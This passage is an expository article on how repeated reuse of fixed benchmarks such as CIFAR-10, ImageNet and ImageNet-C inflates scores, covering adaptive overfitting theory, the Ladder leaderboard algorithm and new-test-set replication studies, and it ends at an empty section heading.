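# Benchmark overfitting over time: how repeated use of a fixed robustness benchmark erodes what it measures

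## What a robustness benchmark measures and how repeated use can spoil it

A robustness benchmark is a fixed public test that scores a machine learning model on inputs that have been altered or were collected differently from its training data. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are programs, now almost always neural networks, that assign a photograph a label such as "frog" or "truck". A classifier that labels clean photographs well may fail on noisy, blurred or foggy ones. Researchers use the term distribution shift for any systematic difference between a model's training data and its later inputs. Nobody can list in advance every shift that will occur in use, so a benchmark tests a small sample of them. Researchers treat the score as a guide to unforeseen robustness, meaning performance under kinds of change that the developers did not know about when they built the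 model.

A benchmark score is most reliable as a measure of robustness to unforeseen conditions when the benchmark is first released. Some years later, thousands of people may have trained, adjusted and selected models with that score in mind, and the score can then rise faster than robustness to unforeseen conditions does.

### Training, validation and test sets

Developers usually divide their labelled images into three parts. They fit the network's parameters on the training set. They compare versions of the network on the validation set to decide how many layers to use, how long to train, and which refinements to keep. They use the test set only at the end, to estimate how often the finished classifier will be wrong on new images.

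Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, explain why a test set can be used to estimate how a model will perform on new images. Researchers want to know the population error, which is the probability that the model mislabels a new image from the same source. They estimate it with the test error, the share of images in a finite test set that the model mislabels. If nobody used the test images to build or choose the model, the two differ only because of random sampling. With 10,000 test images, the 95% confidence interval extends at most about one percentage point either side of the measured accuracy.

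Using test error to estimate population error assumes that the model is independent of the test set. If a developer compares two versions on the test images and keeps the better one, the choice depends partly on which version happens to suit those particular images, so the chosen version's test error will tend to be lower than its population error. Recht and colleagues call this difference the adaptivity gap.

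The textbook remedy is to leave the test set unused until the end. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt observes in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that practitioners did the opposite and put their test sets on the internet for anyone to use freely. He cites a count of more than 15,000 papers with published evaluations on one small dataset, CIFAR-10, and each may have involved many more unpublished evaluations.

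### CIFAR-10, ImageNet and ImageNet-C

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* assigns 50,000 images to training and 10,000 to testing. It provides no separate validation set, so a careful developer has to set aside some of the training images for one. Experiments on CIFAR-10 take little compute, so Recht and colleagues expected that developers had tuned models on it more than on larger datasets.

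ImageNet is the larger standard. The version in general use comes from an annual competition that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. It has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers kept a hidden test set, withholding its labels and scoring entries on their own server. But according to Recht and colleagues, most papers both developed and tested their models on the 50,000 validation images, whose labels are public. Some researchers keep development and testing separate. For example, *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) reports results on the public validation images but sets aside 50,000 training images for development.

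ImageNet-C, the benchmark at the centre of the robustness literature, uses the same 50,000 photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 corruptions to them, a corruption being an algorithmic alteration that leaves the correct label unchanged. The corruptions fall into four categories:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise;
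- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur;
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness;
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each comes at five severities, which makes 75 altered copies of every photograph and 3,750,000 images in all. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also discouraged training on the 15 corruptions and asked anyone who did so to declare it. They warned that fitting a method to the test types would lead researchers to overestimate its robustness. They allowed other distortions in training and supplied four extra types for tuning, one per category: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (mud or rain on the lens) and saturate (stronger or weaker colours).

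### Mean corruption error

Some corruptions are harder than others, and a plain average would mix the difficulty of the corruption with the quality of the model. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide each model's errors by those of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. Write E(s,c) for the model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and A(s,c) for AlexNet's. The corruption error for c, as a percentage, is

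CE(c) = 100 × [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [A(1,c) + … + A(5,c)]

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values of CE. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better.

In an example with invented error rates, AlexNet mislabels 90% of images with Gaussian noise and 60% of images with altered brightness, averaged over the five severities, while a newer network mislabels 72% and 34.2%. The newer network's corruption errors are 72/90 = 80% and 34.2/60 = 57%, which average 68.5%. (These two corruption errors are the actual values for ResNet-50, a common reference network, whose mCE over all 15 corruption types is 76.7%.) With these rates, mislabeling one percentage point fewer images lowers the corruption error by 1.1 points for noise but by 1.7 points for brightness. A developer who works directly on the mCE therefore gains most per percentage point on the corruptions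 that AlexNet handled well.

A network can also lower its mCE by being a better classifier overall, so Hendrycks and Dietterich computed a relative version that counts only the errors a corruption adds to those on clean images. ResNet-50 scores 105.0% on this version, slightly worse than AlexNet, although it makes far fewer errors in total.

Comparing scores across papers requires some care. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that research groups have used slightly different processing pipelines for ImageNet-C, and many papers report plain average error instead of mCE.

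### How developers try to make models robust

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the training images. Ordinary augmentation uses mild alterations, such as cropping an image or flipping it left to right, and helps even on clean tests. Krizhevsky's baseline network for CIFAR-10 had 18% test error without augmentation and 11% with it. To improve robustness, developers use stronger alterations, such as adding patches of noise or overlaying several distorted copies of an image, so the network learns to give the same label despite them.

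Adversarial training goes further and uses alterations computed to make the model fail. At each step, an algorithm searches for the small change to an image that most increases the network's error, and the network then trains on the altered image. The search is limited to the threat model, the set of alterations an attacker is assumed to be able to make. The most common threat model in this literature limits the change to each pixel separately. A pixel's colour values run from 0 to 255, and on CIFAR-10 the attacker may usually shift each value by at most 8, written 8/255. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) trained its CIFAR-10 networks against attacks of this size.

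The protection can be specific to the attack size used in training. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020), a CIFAR-10 network trained against changes of 8/255 correctly labelled 87% of clean images and 53% of images attacked at that size, but only 18% under attacks of 16/255 and 1% under attacks of 32/255. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) acknowledges that resisting bounded changes does not imply resisting more realistic attackers, but still defends the bounded threat model as useful because a model that fails against those changes will almost certainly fail against such attackers too.

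Corruption tests such as ImageNet-C measure a model's average performance over changes that nobody designed to fool it, whereas adversarial tests search for the worst case within a precisely defined set of changes.

### What fifteen corruptions stand for

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as a model's expected accuracy on randomly drawn photographs, with corruptions drawn at random from the whole range that occurs in the world. They state that the goal is to evaluate models on novel corruptions, and compare this to how easily people cope with a new Instagram filter. The benchmark's 15 known corruption types stand in for an open-ended set of unknown ones.

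An ImageNet-C score rests on two samples of very different quality. One is a sample of 50,000 photographs, and statistical methods can give a good idea of how far to trust it. The other is a sample of 15 corruption types, which the benchmark's designers picked by judgement. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) suggest treating robustness to corruption as a second task on top of classification, with the alterations used in training as a small training set and the benchmark's corruptions as a small test set. On that view, ImageNet-C has a test set of 15 examples, and adding more photographs does not enlarge it.

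### Three ways to lose the meaning of a score

Adaptive overfitting occurs when people choose models using earlier results on the same test examples, which inflates the test score because it partly reflects luck with that particular sample of photographs. Machine learning competitions are the standard example. As Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes, competitors can repeatedly submit a model and check its score on one fixed set of held-out data. Suppose a team trains 100 versions of a CIFAR-10 classifier, each with a true accuracy of 90%. On 10,000 test images, chance alone spreads their scores with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. If the versions err independently, the best will score about 90.75%, and the team will overstate its accuracy by three quarters of a point. Real networks share many of their errors, which shrinks the effect. Testing on fresh images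 from the same source can reveal adaptive overfitting, since luck with the old images does not carry over. Recht and colleagues collected such images for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Overfitting to the shift types makes a benchmark's sample of corruptions less representative. Developers tune a method to the particular corruptions or attacks in the benchmark, so its gain shrinks on other kinds. This can happen even when everyone follows the rules. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on images overlaid with shifted copies of themselves. Motion blur was not among the training alterations, but these images look much like motion-blurred ones, and the networks did markedly better on motion blur. Such gains may not extend to dissimilar corruptions. An augmentation called Patch Gaussian, which adds noise in square patches, cut average error on ImageNet-C from 58.1% to 49.3%, but on ten corruptions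 chosen to look unlike those of ImageNet-C it cut error only from 57.7% to 56.6%.

The four extra types were meant to guard against this, but they do so poorly. Mintun and colleagues consider them too similar to the 15 test types to be of much use. Speckle noise, for example, resembles the noise types already in the test, and Gaussian blur resembles the blurs. Some later work has also included the extra types in the test. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes ImageNet-C as a set of 19 perturbations, and *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) averages its CIFAR-10 corruption scores over 19 types. A developer who had tuned on the extra four, as intended, would then be reporting results partly on the tuning data.

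Training exposure requires no tuning; it occurs when a model's training data already contains the kinds of change that a benchmark is meant to test as new. When ImageNet-C appeared, researchers mostly trained models on ImageNet's fairly clean photographs, so fog or heavy compression was new to the models. Many current models learn from images gathered in bulk from the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched one such collection, LAION-400M, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related concepts, and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts. A model trained on that collection may score well on blurred photographs because it has learned from many of them. That ability is useful, but it is weak evidence of how the model would handle a distortion missing from the web, so Li and colleagues built a replacement benchmark from highly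 artificial distortions.

Adaptive overfitting makes the score wrong even for the benchmark's own corruptions, because the model would do worse on new photographs with the same blur and fog. With the other two problems, the score may be accurate for those 15 corruption types, and the mistake is to assume that it also holds for unknown ones. A test that applies the old corruptions to new photographs could therefore show no drop in accuracy even if the model had severely overfitted to those types.

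New corruption types are the natural check for both overfitting to the shift types and training exposure, but testing on them does not distinguish the two, because either one makes the advantage shrink on unfamiliar changes. Distinguishing them requires knowing what the training data contained and, ideally, training the same network with and without the suspect images to compare the results. Outsiders lack that knowledge for many large models, so they cannot make this comparison.

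### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close together, or so high, that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, use a stricter definition, which requires both that the top models are statistically indistinguishable and that their scores approach the highest level the benchmark seems to permit. If only the first condition holds, they call this stagnation, which a better kind of model may later end. By their index, nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks showed saturation.

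Whether a benchmark counts as saturated depends a good deal on when the top models' scores are considered indistinguishable. Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the statistical uncertainty of that gap. In calculating the uncertainty, they replace the number of test items with its square root so that very large test sets don't dominate. For a test of 50,000 images and scores near 90%, gaps of up to about 5.6 percentage points would count as noise under their rule, compared with about 0.4 points under the ordinary formula, which uses the full 50,000. They report that this choice leaves the ranking of benchmarks by saturation largely unchanged, although it moves most benchmarks to a different band of the index.

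A benchmark can saturate without any overfitting. If models get better at a task, their scores will cluster near the top, and Akhtar and colleagues point out that for a valid benchmark this can mean the task is solved. Conversely, a benchmark can appear sound because it spreads models over a wide range of scores, while much of that spread reflects how closely each model's training resembled the test.

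## What statistical theory predicts about a reused test set

The well-developed mathematical theory of adaptive overfitting mainly concerns how far a model's test score can differ from its true accuracy after people have used the same test set k times. The possible gap depends on the number of models, but much more on whether earlier scores influenced later models.

### Models fixed in advance

Suppose a developer trains k classifiers without looking at the test set and then scores them all at once. For a single classifier, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits the risk of a misleading score. With n test images, the probability that the test error differs from the true error by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). The probability that at least one of the k scores is misleading cannot exceed the sum of the k separate probabilities. Statisticians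 call this step the union bound. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from the resulting formula:

P(at least one score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k·exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

For CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images and δ = 0.05, one classifier's score lies within 1.4 percentage points of its true accuracy. For a thousand classifiers, all the scores lie within 2.3 points, and for a million, within 3.0. Multiplying the number of classifiers, k, by a thousand widens the margin by less than one point because the margin depends on k only through a logarithm.

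Even these margins are too cautious, because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for classifiers of any accuracy. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) computes the probabilities exactly for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, assuming classifiers with a true accuracy of 75.6%. With 95% confidence, as many as 257,397 such classifiers would all score within one percentage point of their true accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees this for only about 550.

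### Letting scores guide the next model

The union bound applies only if the list of classifiers does not depend on the test images. That condition fails when developers look at one model's score before building the next, and an artificial example shows how much this can matter.

Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, each given one of two labels by a coin flip, so no classifier can have a true accuracy above 50%. A developer submits 1,000 random lists of labels without looking at the images. The lists' scores average about 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The developer then reverses every answer in each list that scored below 50%, so that 49.6% becomes 50.4%. This raises the average score to 50.4%. Finally, the developer labels each image by majority vote across the lists.

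On average, about 504 of the 1,000 votes on a test image are correct, with a standard deviation of about 16. The combined classifier, which takes the majority vote, therefore scores about 60% on the test set but 50% on fresh images. If the developer submits 10,000 lists, as many as there are test images, the combined classifier scores about 79% on the test set and still 50% on fresh images.

Blum and Hardt analysed a similar attack, in which the developer discards the low-scoring lists, and proved that the inflation grows in proportion to √(k/n). Competition organisers often round the scores they publish, but this offers little protection unless the rounding is coarser than about 1/√n, which is one percentage point for 10,000 images. Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, rounded to five decimal places, much finer than that threshold.

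The union bound still holds for the 1,000 random lists, which all stay within 2.3 points of 50%. It fails for the combined classifier because the developer could not have written that classifier down in advance. Each list can score above or below half, so there are 2^1000 possible patterns of feedback, and each leads to its own combined classifier. A valid union bound has to count all of them. Replacing k = 1,000 with 2^1000 in the formula raises the allowed error to 18.7 points, which is more than the 10 points the attack achieves. The logarithm of 2^k is proportional to k, so the allowed error now grows much faster with the number of lists than when the formula used the logarithm of k.

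### The cost of answering every question

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) began the general study of this problem, now called adaptive data analysis. An analyst asks k questions about a population, such as how often a given classifier is right, and may choose each question based on earlier answers. Someone with a sample of n examples must answer every question to within an error α. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) gives the sample sizes needed in three situations, stated here without constants and minor factors.

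| How the analyst asks and the holder answers | Examples needed | Effect of raising k from 100 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions fixed in advance, exact sample averages | log k / α² | 2 times as many |
| Adaptive questions, exact sample averages | k / α² | 100 times as many |
| Adaptive questions, averages with added noise | √k / α² | 10 times as many |

Adding random noise to the published scores makes them more trustworthy, though each one is less exact. In the coin-flip example, the developer has to distinguish a list that scores 50.4% from one that scores 49.6%. If the organiser adds noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points to every score, the developer will often reverse the wrong lists, and the vote reaches only about 52.4%.

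Dwork and colleagues borrowed noise-adding methods from differential privacy, a standard developed to protect personal records. An algorithm meets this standard if changing any one record barely alters the probability of any output. They proved that when an analyst accesses the data only through such an algorithm, averages on the sample stay close to the true population values, however the analyst chooses the questions. The reusable holdout that Google Research describes applies this result to test sets, and developers can use it without understanding differential privacy.

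Bassily and colleagues cite proofs that, for sufficiently complex data, the sample any method needs to answer k adaptive questions grows at least as fast as √k. Dwork and colleagues found a method that can answer almost exponentially many adaptive questions when the range of possible data points is limited, but its running time grows with the number of those points, which makes it impractical for images.

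### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt noticed that a leaderboard has an easier job than answering every question. It needs an accurate figure only for the best model so far. Their algorithm, the Ladder, works as follows:

1. The organiser chooses a step size η, for example 0.05 (five percentage points), and keeps a record of the lowest published error.
2. A developer submits a classifier, and the organiser computes its test error privately.
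3. If the error beats the record by more than η, the organiser rounds it to the nearest multiple of η, publishes it and makes it the new record.
4. Otherwise the organiser publishes the old record again.

After an unsuccessful submission, the developer learns only that it was not a clear improvement. The Ladder therefore hides the many tiny score differences that the majority-vote attack depends on.

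The proof counts the possible histories of feedback. Errors lie between 0 and 1, so with η = 0.05 the record can fall only about 20 times, whether developers submit a thousand classifiers or a million. All the feedback can be reconstructed from which submissions set a record and what the new values were. Blum and Hardt show that (1/η + 2)·log₂(4k/η) bits are enough for k submissions, or about 360 bits for a thousand submissions and 580 for a million. In the coin-flip example, the developer learned one bit from every submission, so a million submissions would have yielded a million bits.

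The union bound must now cover 2^360 possible classifiers for a thousand submissions, or 2^580 for a million. On 10,000 images, this gives margins of about 11 and 14 points respectively, plus the five-point step. This is a weak guarantee for a real leaderboard, but the error again depends on the number of submissions only through its logarithm. With a well-chosen step, the error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/3), where n is the test set size. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the rate to n^(−0.4) with a randomised version. Blum and Hardt proved that no method can do better than about √(log k / n) for k submissions.

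Blum and Hardt also built a version of the Ladder that doesn't require the organiser to choose a step size. It publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two models. In a simulated vote attack on 4,000 labels, an ordinary leaderboard became badly biased, whereas this version's error was no larger than expected from the best of k random guesses. They then applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality. There had been little overfitting, and the new rankings differed from Kaggle's by less than statistical noise. Later experiments with AI agents used a form of the Ladder that returns a single bit.

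Nobody can enforce the Ladder on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet-C, because the labels are public and developers can compute any score they like. Blum and Hardt suggest that developers may follow it without knowing, if they use the test set only to see whether a new model scores well above the previous best. This is a hypothesis about developers' habits, and it does not fit a developer who keeps a change because it gained 0.2 points.

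*The Ladder*'s guarantee also assumes that a team does not spread its submissions over several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Thousands of research groups using a public benchmark, each comparing new models with its own previous best and reading the others' papers, may together resemble one participant with thousands of accounts. If so, each group's self-restraint protects the test set less than the single-team result suggests.

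### Why practice may be milder than the worst case

Recht and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found little sign of adaptive overfitting. Worst-case theory allows for a great deal of it, so researchers looked for features of ordinary model development, absent from the vote attack, that could explain the difference.

Mania and colleagues point to the similarity of the models. They took 66 ImageNet classifiers and counted how often the two models in each of the 2,145 pairs were both right or both wrong on an image. The average was 85%, compared with 62% if the models had made their mistakes independently. All 66 were right on 27.8% of the images and all were wrong on 4.7%. The union bound adds up the k failure probabilities as if each model had a separate chance of a lucky score. Similar models tend to be lucky together, so the true risk is smaller than the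 sum. For ImageNet, they calculate that accounting for this allows about four times as many models, or roughly a million, within the same one-point margin.

The effect was larger in an automated search for CIFAR-10 network designs. Twenty randomly selected designs had an average accuracy of 96.8% and agreed on 97.5% of images, compared with about 93.8% if their errors had been independent. This similarity allowed about ten times as many models to be tested on the same test set.

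These multipliers apply to models fixed in advance. Mania and colleagues also prove a result for adaptive choices, but it requires that a fairly small set of reference models resemble every model the developer might build after any possible sequence of scores. Most of those models are never built, so the condition is hard to check. The fourfold gain therefore does not measure how much similarity protects a benchmark after years of adaptive use.

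Having more classes may also limit overfitting. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, consider an attacker who knows nothing about the labels. A random guess is right half the time with two classes but usually wrong with many, so its score reveals less about the labels. They prove that with m classes the attacker needs at least about m times as many queries to gain a given advantage, as long as the number of queries k is roughly below n/m, where n is the size of the test set. For ImageNet that limit is only about 50, and beyond it the bias their bound allows grows in proportion to k/n. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later settled how much overfitting is possible for any number of classes.

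Real developers know far more than this attacker. The correct label is usually among a good ImageNet model's top few predictions, so an attacker who considers only the top two reduces 1,000 classes to two. Feldman and colleagues tried this with the outputs of a model with about 75% accuracy. Their best attack gained about 3 points from 5,000 queries, or one query for every ten images. The coin-flip example gained 10 points at the same ratio, so the protection is partial. Even the 3-point gain took a deliberate attack, and Feldman and colleagues think a well-intentioned developer is less likely to carry out something so elaborate by accident.

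Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, are dissatisfied with both explanations. They note that the strongest version of the similarity calculation, which allows about 100 million models, assumes that models err independently on hard images, and that the theorem about classes concerns an artificial distribution. They also reject the proposal that researchers make little use of papers more than a year or two old, because it can't be tested.

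Their own approach measures a model's description length, the smallest number of bits that would let an expert referee reproduce its result. They imagine that the referee knows everything published before the test set was created and nothing published since. A description can mention "momentum", an older optimisation technique, without explaining it, because the referee already knows it. Batch normalisation, a training technique invented later, has to be described in full because it may have become popular through its success on the test set.

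A model with a b-bit description is one of at most about 2^b models, all of which the referee could have listed before seeing any test image. The union bound therefore applies, however many failed attempts preceded the published model. The vote classifier does badly by this measure because its description has to record whether the developer reversed each of the 1,000 lists. Real networks do better. Arora and Zhang describe the 152-layer network ResNet-152 in 426 bits if the referee already knows AlexNet and each character of English counts as one bit. If AlexNet has to be explained from scratch and each word counts as ten bits, the description takes 1,032 bits.

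ResNet-152's measured error is 4.49%, where a prediction counts as wrong only if the correct label is not among the network's top five guesses. The two descriptions give upper bounds of 7.39% and 9.49% on its true error, each with 95% confidence. These bounds rule out the collapse that the worst case allows. They do not show that small improvements are genuine, because they are 2.9 to 5 points above the measured error, while only 0.8 points separate ResNet-152 from DenseNet-264, the other network examined.

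### Benchmarks that report several scores

The Ladder relies on a single record to beat. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, study benchmarks with several criteria, such as accuracy on different tasks, which users may weight as they wish. Suppose three models arrive in turn, with errors on two tasks of 10% and 90%, 40% and 40%, and 90% and 10%. With equal weights, their average errors are 50%, 40% and 50%, so the third model sets no record and the Ladder would publish nothing new. But for a user who cares only about the second task, the third model is the best by 30 points. A leaderboard that serves this user has to publish the third model's score, and developers then learn more about the test set.

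Allouah and Duchi ask how many test examples a benchmark needs to report the best score among k submissions to a fixed accuracy, for any weighting of the criteria a user may request. With a fixed number of criteria, the requirement grows only as log k. It grows exponentially with the number of criteria, and at about log k criteria it reaches √k, the number needed to answer every adaptive question. For a million submissions, the natural logarithm of k is about 14 and the square root is 1,000. Publishing the name of an approximately best model without its score does not avoid the √k requirement.

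The proof builds long sequences of models in which each new one is clearly the best under some weighting. Every submission then produces informative feedback, so the leaderboard answers a general adaptive query each time. Such sequences are much shorter if users may compare models on only one criterion at a time. In that case, the penalty reaches √k only when the number of criteria is comparable to k.

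Allouah and Duchi also simulated attacks on archived results from four language-model benchmarks: HELM Capabilities, HELM Lite, LiveBench and the Open LLM Leaderboard. They chose two models and created thousands of combinations, each of which randomly assigned every question to one of the two. The simulated attacker submitted these combinations, then formed a final one by majority vote, much as in the coin-flip example. Under single-score feedback, the attacker saw a combination's overall score only when it set a new record. Under multi-criteria feedback, the attacker saw a combination's task scores unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on one. The attacks used 32,768 submissions, or 2,048 for LiveBench.

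Allouah and Duchi then compared the best published score with the best score on questions they had held back, recording the largest gap in each of 250 trials. The 90th percentile of these gaps, averaged over the four benchmarks, was 8.36 percentage points with multi-criteria feedback and 4.14 with a single score. The final combination ranked first on the reused questions in 95.2% of trials with multi-criteria feedback and 48.5% with a single score, but it never ranked first on the held-back questions.

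The Ladder's protection comes from ignoring small gains, but in these attacks any new record counted, however slight. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, the share of false winners under single-score feedback fell from 56.0% to 8.4%. With the same requirement, the share under multi-criteria feedback was still 66.8%.

The attacker in these simulations was designed to exploit the feedback, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the same problem. They do not study ImageNet-C, so applying their result to it is an inference. The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so it means little that ImageNet-C's 15 separate corruption scores are close in number to the logarithm of a million. How developers use those scores matters more. If they look only at the mean corruption error, which weights the corruptions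 in a single fixed way, the Ladder argument still applies. Developers may overfit the benchmark faster if they switch between weightings, favouring noise in one project and weather in another. Some corruptions, such as the three kinds of noise, are similar, which should limit the number of ways a model can become the best.

### New photographs and new corruptions

All these results concern fresh examples from the same population. For ImageNet-C, that means new photographs with the same 15 corruptions, so the results don't cover new types of corruption.

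A short instruction may show a developer exactly what a benchmark tests while adding little to a model's description length. For example, "Also train on motion-blurred images" has 35 characters, or about 35 bits at Arora and Zhang's lower rate. Adding it to the 426-bit description of ResNet-152 would raise the guaranteed error by only about a tenth of a point, because the instruction contains almost no information about particular photographs.

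Mintun and colleagues suggest counting the corruption types themselves as the test examples. With n = 15, Hoeffding's formula then gives a margin of 35 percentage points for a single untuned model. Even that margin assumes that the 15 types were drawn at random from all possible corruptions, which they were not.

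## New test sets collected to match CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In theory, adaptive overfitting can be severe, and the arguments from model similarity and description length only make it plausible that it is milder in practice. A more direct check is to collect new images in the same way as the old ones and test existing models on them. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) did this for CIFAR-10 in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, which introduced the CIFAR-10.1 test set. A year later, the same team extended the work to ImageNet with ImageNetV2.

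### Repeating the original procedure

CIFAR-10's creators took their pictures from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small images that search engines had returned for about 75,000 nouns. They left many suitable pictures unused, so Recht and colleagues could go back to the same source. Recht and colleagues matched every CIFAR-10 image to its exact duplicate in Tiny Images to find the search keyword behind it, then listed the 25 most common keywords in each of the ten classes. This step matters because the classes have odd contents. For example, the most common keyword for airplanes is "stealth bomber".

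One author took the role of the original student labellers and picked about 9,000 candidate images. A second author removed unclear ones. They then drew about 2,000 images from the rest, with the same mix of keywords as CIFAR-10, and removed near-duplicates of the original images. They ran no classifier on the new images until the set was complete.

For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues searched the photo site Flickr for pictures from roughly the same years as ImageNet's. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, selected the pictures that showed a given class from grids of 48. At least ten workers judged each picture. The share who selected it is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how easily people recognise the labelled object. The grids also contained original validation images, which let the team estimate their selection frequencies too. The team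 then chose ten new pictures for each of the 1,000 classes, 10,000 in total, matching each class's original distribution of selection frequencies.

### A drop with three possible sources

Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The table gives some of the 2019 results, with each model's rank among all those tested.

| Test | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop | Rank, old and new |
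|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 31, 31 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 23, 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1, 1 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64, 64 |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43, 44 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21, 21 |
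| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1, 3 |

To analyse the drop, Recht and colleagues split it into three parts. Write S for the original test set and D for the population of images it came from, and S′ and D′ for the new test set and its population. For any one model,

error on S′ − error on S = (error on D − error on S) + (error on D′ − error on D) + (error on S′ − error on D′)

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the part caused by reusing the old test set. The second is the distribution gap, which arises if the new collection procedure produced slightly different images. The third is sampling error, which is about one point for 10,000 images and so cannot explain an 11-point drop.

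The other two brackets both contain the model's error on D, which nobody can measure. AlexNet's 12.5-point gap could therefore come entirely from adaptivity, entirely from the change in distribution, or from any mixture of the two. One model's results can't separate these effects, but results from a decade of models can help, because the two gaps should behave differently over time. Researchers building later models could learn from more published results and more rounds of tuning on the same images. If that tuning mostly fitted models to those particular images, later models should have larger adaptivity gaps, and gains on the old test should carry over less and less to the new one.

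### What the fitted lines show

Recht and colleagues plotted new accuracy against original accuracy and found nearly straight lines:

CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × original − 72.7

ImageNet: new = 1.11 × original − 20.2

The 95% confidence intervals for the slopes are 1.63 to 1.76 on CIFAR-10 and 1.07 to 1.19 on ImageNet. For the new ImageNet images, the fitted line predicts accuracies of 42.5% for AlexNet and 71.8% for PNASNet, close to the measured 44.0% and 72.2%. PNASNet led AlexNet by 26.4 points on the original images and by 28.2 on the new ones. If five points of PNASNet's original accuracy had come only from fitting the old validation images, it would have lost them on the new images, and its lead would have shrunk to about 21 points.

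The rankings barely changed. PNASNet fell from first to third and the closely related NASNet rose from fourth to first, but both scored 72.2% on the new test set. Even some tiny gains carried over to the new test sets. In the 2018 experiments, adding Cutout augmentation to one CIFAR-10 network raised its accuracy by only 0.12 points on the original test set and by about 1.5 points on the new one.

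A slope above 1 is easy to over-interpret, because whether later models held up better or worse depends on the scale. The 2018 paper also compares error rates as ratios, and on that scale the better models look worse. The error rates of several strong networks roughly tripled, while those of simpler ones grew by a factor of 1.7 to 2.3.

A simple model that Recht and colleagues offer as an illustration helps here. Every image has a difficulty, every classifier has a skill, and the chance of a correct label depends on the difference between them. If difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a classifier of skill s has accuracy

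Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability, so that 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 84% and 2 becomes 98%. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, every model's value inside the brackets falls by the same amount. Near 50% such a fall costs many points of accuracy, and near 100% it costs few.

On CIFAR-10, a fall of 0.45 on the probit scale takes the random-features model from 85.6% to 73.1% and the best network from 98.4% to 95.5%, both matching what Recht and colleagues observed. The steep slope of 1.69 is therefore about what uniformly harder images would produce, even if later models have no special robustness. Extra tuning to the old test images would have put the best network below the curve predicted by a uniform fall. The network sits on that curve, which is evidence against growing overfitting.

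The same calculation fits ImageNet slightly less well. Based on AlexNet's drop, it predicts just under 74% for PNASNet, about 1.5 points more than PNASNet scored. But VGG-19, an older network, falls 1.2 points short of its prediction and ResNet-152 falls 1.0 short, so the shortfall hardly grows with newer models. A slightly different spread of difficulty or a little overfitting could explain it.

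### Harder images, or a uniform loss?

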